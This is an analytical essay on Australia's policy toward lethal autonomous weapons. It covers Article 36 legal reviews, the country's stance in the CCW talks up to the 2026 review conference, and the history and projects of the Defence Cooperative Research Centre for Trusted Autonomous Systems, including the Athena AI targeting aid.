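The Australian Defence Force took the problem seriously and convened expert meetings on the legal review of autonomous weapons in Sydney in March 2023 and April 2024. The second drew participants from eight states. Wolf, Sanders, Liivoja and colleagues (2024) summarised the discussion in *Advancing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Sharing methods in this way could improve reviews, but only those of governments that want to do them well.

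The Human Rights Commission made a similar objection to the parliamentary inquiry in 2024. It objected that Article 36 reviews are secret and rely on good faith, and that a state faces no consequence for failing to conduct one. It went further by saying it was "arguably impossible" for AI ever to comply with proportionality, because a machine cannot understand the value of human life. That claim is too sweeping, at least for weapons used far from civilians. The commission's criticism of the review process does not depend on it and is much harder to answer.

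Rain Liivoja, a law professor at the University of Queensland who co-wrote the Sydney report, told the inquiry that humanitarian law was a "sufficient foundational basis", though many of its rules might need fresh interpretation. He accepted that when an autonomous system breaks the law, there may be nobody with the intent required for a criminal conviction, but said the state that chose to use the system is then responsible. This fills part of what the commission called a "responsibility vacuum". However, a state that owes reparations still cannot be imprisoned, and a commander has less reason to be careful if only the state will be held responsible.

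The parliamentary subcommittee sided with Liivoja and found existing law, particularly Article 36, adequate. Yet in the same chapter it said that Defence "will need to develop" ways of testing and verifying AI systems before they enter service. The quality of a legal review of such a weapon depends on the quality of these tests, so the subcommittee was relying partly on methods that Defence had yet to develop.

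### Would a ban on useless weapons cost anything?

The government's claim that uncontrolled weapons have no military use is hard to reconcile with its opposition to a ban. If the claim is true, a country gives up nothing by renouncing these weapons.

The claim is doubtful. In its 2016 statement, Australia also recognised that mines other than anti-personnel mines, which are mostly anti-vehicle mines, would "continue to have a military utility for many states". Once soldiers have laid such a mine, nobody controls which vehicle sets it off. The comparison with autonomous weapons is imperfect, because a mine stays where it is and its trigger works predictably, but it shows that armies can find a use for weapons they do not control after release. Australia nonetheless wanted the CCW to make these mines easier to detect or to restrict their use. Australia also feared that armed groups would acquire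 cheap autonomous weapons, which implies that somebody would find them useful.

A defender of the government could reply that rivals would ignore the treaty, but this matters only if the weapons are useful, since a rival gains nothing by secretly keeping useless ones. A stronger reply is that negotiators might set out to ban uncontrolled weapons and end up with a treaty that also prohibited useful ones.

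How serious that risk is depends on what "control" means. Australia described its "system of control" in a 2019 paper to the expert group. Defence told the 2024 inquiry that this approach consists of layers of governance, policies and procedures and applies to every technology. On this view, control extends beyond the person who approves a strike, so a weapon that picks its own targets could count as controlled if the military has tested and reviewed it, trained its operators and limited its mission.

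This reasonably describes how armed forces work, since no soldier personally controls everything a missile does. But it makes the claim about uncontrolled weapons nearly true by definition, because almost any weapon a professional military fields will have been through some such process. Supporters of a ban want meaningful human control, which is a narrower standard, and a treaty based on it could prohibit weapons that Australia regards as controlled and wants to keep.

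States had options between a total ban and no treaty at all. SIPRI (2025) found that governments weigh finer distinctions at home than they express in multilateral talks, which can make the debate falsely appear to be only about whether to negotiate a binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest, according to SafeGround's *Australia and autonomous weapons* (2025), a campaign primer. Australia could have accepted a prohibition on weapons that nobody can control, and then argued about the rest. The main drawback would have been less freedom to decide for itself what counts as control.

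### From "premature" to "not yet ripe"

Over time the government called more proposals "premature", a word which suggests that a ban might be acceptable later. In August 2021 Josh Wilson, a Labor member of parliament, asked Defence about its position. Defence answered that it was premature to "ban or to otherwise agree on a new legal framework", which extended the objection to regulation short of a ban. It cited a lack of consensus and of understanding of the technology.

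In *Australia's Position on Autonomous Weapons Inadequate; Time for Clearer Policy*, published by the campaign group SafeGround, McNabb (2021) quoted that answer and replied that a ban was "overdue". McNabb also said that the Australian delegation made helpful suggestions on minor points at the expert group's September 2021 meeting but rejected proposed limits on autonomy. This is a campaigner's account, but it fits what Defence had told Wilson.

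New Zealand, a close partner of Australia, had by then taken the opposite position. In May 2021 its disarmament minister, Phil Twyford, committed himself to building an alliance of countries in support of a binding instrument. New Zealand faced the same uncertainty about definitions but did not consider it a reason to wait.

The policy did not change when Labor won office in May 2022. In 2023 Australia told the UN General Assembly that "the time is not yet ripe" to negotiate a binding instrument (Human Rights Watch 2024). Human Rights Watch complained that Australia had been saying much the same for a decade and preferred voluntary measures, such as a US declaration on responsible military AI. The complaint is fair because, although Australia named what was missing in 2018, it never said how much agreement or understanding would be enough.

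Australia nevertheless voted for the General Assembly's first resolution on LAWS, in December 2023. The vote was consistent with its policy because the resolution acknowledged "serious concerns" and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. RAND Australia told the parliamentary inquiry that the resolution "still simply calls for more discussion and review". A second resolution, in 2024, led to informal consultations in New York. A third passed on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

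At the New York consultations on 12 May 2025, an Australian diplomat spoke for 21 countries, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Japan. The statement, *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), was mainly about where to hold the talks. The 21 governments said a process outside the expert group "would take us backwards rather than forwards", because the group had the military, technical and legal expertise and offered the best chance of an outcome every state could accept.

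Australia had good reason for this preference, because Russia and the United States belong to the CCW, and a treaty without them would not bind the countries whose weapons matter most. But Australia also knew the drawbacks of the consensus rule. In a November 2025 working paper, *General exchange of views* (2025), its diplomats protested that the treaty's annual meeting had shrunk to a single day and demanded an end to "obstructionist tactics". They also said they remained convinced that the CCW was equipped to deal with new weapons technologies.

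### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 November 2026, tested that confidence. The expert group had finished its report in September, and members had to decide what to do with it. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed on 23 October that they negotiate a protocol and complete a draft by 2028. Six days later, a committee of the General Assembly voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to move to negotiations. Australia was not among the five opponents, which *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists as the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel.

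In September, Russia had already made a case similar to Australia's. It said that humanitarian law fully applied to weapons using AI, that LAWS had humanitarian advantages, that human control was important but each state should decide how to exercise it, and that nobody had shown a need for new prohibitions. The resemblance shows how easily a government that wants no limits at all can use the same argument, but it doesn't discredit the argument, and Australia had been more open about the risks.

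The conference began badly when Russia blocked the agenda on the Monday. Most members backed Schialer's proposal early in the week, and Stop Killer Robots put its own count in the title of *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening delegates had put every operative part of the proposal in square brackets to mark disagreement. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", a term that hardly anybody seemed to understand, and later just "an instrument".

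At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still called for members to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

The members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the result a "significant achievement", ABC News reported. The agreement continued the talks and set a date, but a member that objected to the word "negotiate" in 2026 can also refuse to adopt a binding protocol in 2028.

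Seven countries, including New Zealand but not Australia, had proposed negotiations before the conference. Løvold, who writes for the advocacy group Lex International, blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) added Israel. Neither account mentions Australia. Løvold concluded that governments serious about legal rules would now have to pursue them outside the CCW. Australia and its twenty partners had told the UN eighteen months earlier that doing so would be a step backwards.

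## The Defence Cooperative Research Centre for Trusted Autonomous Systems

Australia's defence industry minister, Christopher Pyne, was setting up a centre for research on military autonomy while the country's diplomats were calling a ban premature. He announced the centre on 6 July 2017, four months before the researchers wrote to Turnbull. His *$50 million for Industry and Defence to work together* (2017) offered A$8 million a year, up to A$50 million over seven years. The money came from the Next Generation Technologies Fund, which Defence had created to pay for research on future military technology.

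Australia had backed more than 215 cooperative research centres since 1990, and Defence had taken part in several. Under the new model, Defence chose the research field and tied each centre to goals for the armed forces. A company had to lead every project, and universities contributed research.

Pyne appointed Jim McDowell as chair. McDowell was chancellor of the University of South Australia and had earlier run BAE Systems Australia, a subsidiary of the British arms manufacturer. He drew up the plan for the centre with a panel that included Ian Chubb, a former Australian chief scientist, and Hugh Durrant-Whyte, the British defence ministry's chief science adviser.

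On 18 December 2017, six weeks after the researchers' letter became public, Pyne announced that the centre had been formed. The Minister for Defence Industry's *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre Formed* (2017) lists four founding members: BAE Systems Australia, RMIT University in Melbourne, the weapons company DefendTex and the Department of Defence. Queensland won a competition to host the headquarters, and its government matched the federal money with A$50 million in cash and in kind. iTnews' *Defence gets its autonomous systems CRC* reported that the Queensland University of Technology (QUT) would house the centre, which could be worth more than A$121 million once industry had contributed.

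Pyne's department launched the centre in Brisbane on 23 May 2018, at a major international robotics conference that Australia's chief defence scientist, Alex Zelinsky, was convening that year. Pyne did not mention weapons in the launch announcement, *First Defence Cooperative Research Centre launched* (Minister for Defence Industry, 2018), or in either of his 2017 announcements.

The rules on intellectual property favoured industry. According to *Defence Cooperative Research Centre Program*, a brochure from Defence's research arm, the Defence Science and Technology Group, the company in a project would generally own what the project produced. Defence got a free licence for research only. The company could therefore sell its product to other armed forces, subject to export controls on sensitive technology, and Defence would have to buy the product to use it in the field.

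### The first three projects

The centre began with three projects, one for sea, one for land, and one for air and space. Pyne's December list gave only each project's theme and the companies and universities that were to take part.

| Domain | Lead company | Theme | Universities listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maritime | Thales Australia | Operations near the coast | Curtin, Flinders, QUT, Sydney, UNSW, Western Australia |
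| Land | BAE Systems Australia | Networked autonomy | Adelaide, Deakin, Flinders, Melbourne, QUT, RMIT, Sydney, UTS |
| Air and space | Lockheed Martin Australia | Persistent autonomy | Adelaide, ANU, Griffith, Melbourne |

Pyne argued that existing robots worked well in mines and factories, which are controlled environments, but did not suit "the uncertain situations in which Defence operates". A mining company can map its roads, keep strangers off the site and rely on a satellite signal for its driverless trucks, whereas a military vehicle faces an enemy who will jam the signal, block the road and put out decoys.

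Walsh was wary of battlefields for much the same reason, but while Pyne concluded that Australia should fund better robots, Walsh concluded that it should help ban one use of them. A country could do both, for example by developing a vehicle that navigates without satellites but not allowing it to choose whom to kill.

### What "trusted" meant

The word "trusted" in the centre's name could refer to a machine's reliability, its users' confidence in it, or human control over its use of force. A reliable machine does what its designers intended, even in bad conditions. Users' confidence is justified if they rely on the machine when it deserves it and check it otherwise. Human control depends on who decides to attack.

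A machine could be trustworthy in the first two respects without being under human control. Suppose an automatic gun guarding a base nearly always identifies attackers correctly. The soldiers operating it come to trust it because it is reliable, and they stop checking each target before it fires, which reduces their control over it.

The founders' clearest promise was reliability. Pyne wanted systems that were "highly trusted, robust and resilient", and Zelinsky, in the brochure, wanted "reliable, dependable and resilient" technology for unpredictable warfare. They also promised some form of justified confidence, since the centre's stated purpose at its launch was "trusted and effective cooperation between humans and machines", and people cannot cooperate well with a machine whose limits they don't know. But they did not explain how to test whether users trusted a machine too much or too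 little.

They made no promise about control over force. "Cooperation" implies that people have some role, but that role could range from approving every strike to merely sending the machine out. The Queensland Government's directory entry *Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited (TAS)* later included "highly self-determining and self-aware systems" among the centre's aims. A self-determining vehicle might choose only its own route, but the phrase does not limit it to that.

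The centre's name offered little reassurance to people asking for meaningful human control, though Defence could fairly answer that rules on the use of force belong in military policy rather than in a research centre's charter. The centre's staff later helped write the Defence Science and Technology Group's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, which treats trust and control as separate matters under the headings "How can AI be trusted?" and "How is AI controlled?"

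### The signatories' universities

Pyne's three project lists named thirteen universities, and staff at all of them except Flinders had signed the letter to Turnbull. *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists fourteen signatories at RMIT, a founding member of the centre, and seven at QUT, its host. A few more worked at Data61, which Pyne said was discussing whether to join the centre.

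The overlap shows how heavily Australia's defence research programme relied on the universities that employed the country's AI researchers. Pyne listed institutions but no individual researchers, so the overlap is not evidence that any signatory worked for the centre. A university's executives can sign a contract with Defence regardless of what its computer scientists think. The universities had not endorsed a ban either, since the signatories wrote as members of the AI research community and gave their employers only as affiliations.

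A researcher could consistently have supported both the letter and the centre, because the signatories did not oppose military AI as such and wanted to "study, create and promote" beneficial uses of AI. Helping Thales to clear sea mines, for example, would not conflict with that view.

The two positions are harder to combine in work on recognising people and vehicles, because similar software could warn a soldier about a civilian or pick a target for a drone. The ownership rule made the problem worse, since a university researcher on such a project would generally have no say over what the company did with the software next. A ban would have eased the problem by prohibiting the use the researcher objected to.

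### What the centre built

The centre had completed 23 projects by 2024, its chief executive, Glen Schafer, said in a Defence Connect profile. The federal grant had paid for six of them. Thales's project became "MCM in a Day", which used teams of underwater and surface craft to clear mines before an amphibious landing. The aim was to clear mines faster and keep sailors out of the minefield.

BAE's project produced TAGVIEW, a system that lets several uncrewed ground vehicles carry out a mission together while identifying and evading threats. Autonomous versions of the M113, an old tracked troop carrier, took part in the Talisman Sabre exercise in 2025, according to a BAE photograph published with McHerron's *More than just uncrewed* (2026). According to the article's summary, "fully autonomous capabilities remain elusive".

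Lockheed Martin no longer appeared on the centre's later lists of project leaders, and Boeing was added with a surveillance project. DefendTex worked on searching with expendable drones, according to an early edition of Trusted Autonomous Systems' *Smart, Small & Many*. A smaller company, Consunet, built software that allocates radio frequencies when many users and an enemy are competing for them. Lockheed Martin, which had worked with the company for more than three years, praised Consunet's contribution to Australia's new air battle management system.

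Most of these accounts come from the centre or its partners, who had an interest in presenting the work as a success. The programme's rules required an external evaluation in the second-last year of funding, which should be a better guide to value for money than Schafer's profile.

### Athena AI

The best-documented project is Athena AI, a targeting aid that two small Queensland companies, Skyborne Technologies and Cyborg Dynamics, developed with the centre. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* (Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works and how the team designed it. The software examines images for non-combatants, protected symbols, and signs of surrender or injury. When it finds one, it alerts the operator that the person or object cannot be targeted.

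Suppose an operator is using a drone's camera to follow an armed truck through a town. The truck passes a clinic with a red cross on its roof. Athena marks the clinic as protected and displays a confidence level for that classification, along with the probability that a blast would damage the building. The operator holds fire. A minute later the truck has moved on and a blast would reach different people and buildings, so the operator must decide again. The software is meant to reduce the mental effort this takes.

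If the software marks a fighter as a civilian, the operator may lose a chance to attack. A more dangerous mistake is overlooking a civilian standing in shadow, because the operator sees no warning and may take that as permission to fire. A confidence score is little help with this mistake, since the software has no score to display for someone it has not detected.

The design team tried to deal with such problems from the start. A former military legal officer wrote scenarios that required hard decisions based on limited intelligence. Lawyers, philosophers and human-factors specialists then worked out which rules the software should follow and set them out in a 70-page framework, which the team reviews every six months. The team also kept a table of ethical risks, recording who had to deal with each one and by when. Operators were to learn when to trust the software and when to cross-check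 it, and humans were to remain responsible for every decision.

This is a serious attempt at justified confidence, and Athena also leaves the decision to attack with a person. But Roberson and colleagues mostly described a process. They gave no error rates, and independent testing of how well people performed with the software was still planned. Five of the six authors worked for the centre or for Athena AI, so the account is an insider's. Schafer reported that Athena had attracted several million dollars in further investment and military orders from Australia and allied countries.

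### Ethics and law

The centre put more effort into ethics and law than its founding announcements suggested. Its staff helped run a three-day workshop in Canberra in July 2019, attended by more than 100 people from 45 organisations. Devitt, Gan and colleagues (2020) wrote up the results as a method for developers, based on responsibility, governance, trust, law and traceability. Two of the four authors belonged to the centre. The report was not an official Defence position, and developers could follow its method without ruling out any type of weapon in advance.

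Some of this work could improve the Article 36 reviews that Australia relied on in its case against a ban. Reviewers usually see a weapon late in the buying process, when it is expensive to change. Athena's developers instead consulted weapons-law specialists while they were still designing the software. If a weapon would fail review because it cannot recognise surrender, it is much better to find that out before building it.

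The centre turned its methods into the Responsible AI for Defence toolkit, which helps developers identify and manage the legal, regulatory and ethical problems of an autonomous system. It also wrote a code of practice for autonomous vessels and set up a website that guides operators through the regulations for such systems. Rachel Horne, who led this work, said in Spatial Source's *Code of practice for autonomous vehicles* (2021) that autonomous systems needed the trust of government, regulators, operators and "the broader community". Schafer similarly thought technology without trust would lack a "social licence". Trust in this sense means public acceptance, which an organisation can win by deserving it or through good publicity.

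Roberson and colleagues recognised that a toolkit has limited effect if developers may ignore it, and wrote that responsible innovation in defence would need "mandates" in buying and testing. The Australian Department of Defence has since moved some way towards that. Its *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) sets three department-wide requirements, beginning with compliance with Australian and international law and adherence to "values-based principles".

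### The charge that it advanced autonomous weapons

Campaigners objected to the centre's ethics programme. Caldwell (2020), in *Australia Out of the Loop*, a report for SafeGround, argued that the centre needed "a clear red line" between acceptable and unacceptable research. Caldwell was most worried by an A$9 million study of the ethics and law of autonomous systems, which the centre ran with the University of Queensland and UNSW Canberra. Caldwell described it as an attempt to program ethics into autonomous weapons and called it "misguided", arguing that delegating a decision to kill would violate human dignity however well the machine behaved. Caldwell thought Defence's ethics initiatives would stay "hollow" until it ruled out such weapons.

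Caldwell was more favourable to the project that became Athena, and wrote that systems which assist human decisions could be "a positive advancement". Caldwell did not claim that all the centre's work led to killer robots, and thought that Australia could support a ban and still study other military uses of AI.

The centre's defenders can cite Athena, which warns people against unlawful attacks, and the Thales craft, which hunt mines. Schafer said the aim was to "reduce the human cost of conflict". None of the projects the centre has described publicly is a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself. Studying the law of autonomous weapons is also different from building them, and a government needs to have studied that law to review such weapons well.

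This answers the charge that the centre was building autonomous weapons, but not that it helped to make them possible. Autonomous weapons would need both vehicles that coordinate under threat and software that tells civilians from other people. Roberson and colleagues traced Athena's ethical foundations partly to a 2018 proposal, co-written by the centre's Jason Scholz, for a "minimally just" use of AI in autonomous weapons. The idea behind Athena, a tool that advises soldiers, can therefore also be used to restrain a weapon that acts alone.

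Caldwell's demand for a red line was reasonable for the same reason. If the centre never meant to work on weapons outside human control, it would have lost little by promising not to, and its university partners would have known what they were joining.

### After the grant

The federal grant ended on 30 June 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Grant Award View* (2020). It started in March 2018 and lasted a little over six years, about as long as A$50 million would provide funding of A$8 million a year. The programme's rules allowed one extension of up to three years, and Schafer hoped the centre could "continue to play a role".

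The centre continued on a smaller scale as a contractor. The Queensland directory lists it as Trusted Autonomous Systems Limited, formerly Defence CRC TAS Limited. Two websites that compile government contracts, CivicGraph's *DEFENCE CRC TAS LIMITED* and Stoago's *What does DEFENCE CRC TAS LIMITED do for the Australian Government?*, give different counts of its contracts, but both list a A$4.7 million contract with Defence from 2025. CivicGraph dates that contract from 12 June 2025 to 29 June 2026. It is unclear whether Defence has given the company any substantial work since then.

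Defence has meanwhile adopted a new model for research partnerships. In August 2026 the government announced the country's first "Defence Research Centre", which focuses on the military's use of energy, as reported in Australian Defence Magazine's *Australia establishes Defence Research Centre* (2026).

Australia has moved from researching autonomous systems to buying them. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Uncrewed/Autonomous Systems and their integration into the Joint Force*, the government has committed more than A$10 billion to uncrewed and autonomous systems, about 200 times the centre's federal grant. That includes A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Shark submarines, which the navy developed with the American-owned company Anduril. The submarines can gather intelligence and strike targets. The air force is buying the Ghost Bat, an uncrewed combat aircraft built by Boeing.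 Air Vice-Marshal Nicholas Hogan told the parliamentary committee that the Ghost Bat was "semi-autonomous" and that "we always have a person in control of it".

The committee said it had received limited evidence of how Defence ensures that it complies with international policy, but that it was satisfied the armed forces were complying. It still recommended that the government make sure the regulations on Defence's use of autonomous systems were "fit for purpose".
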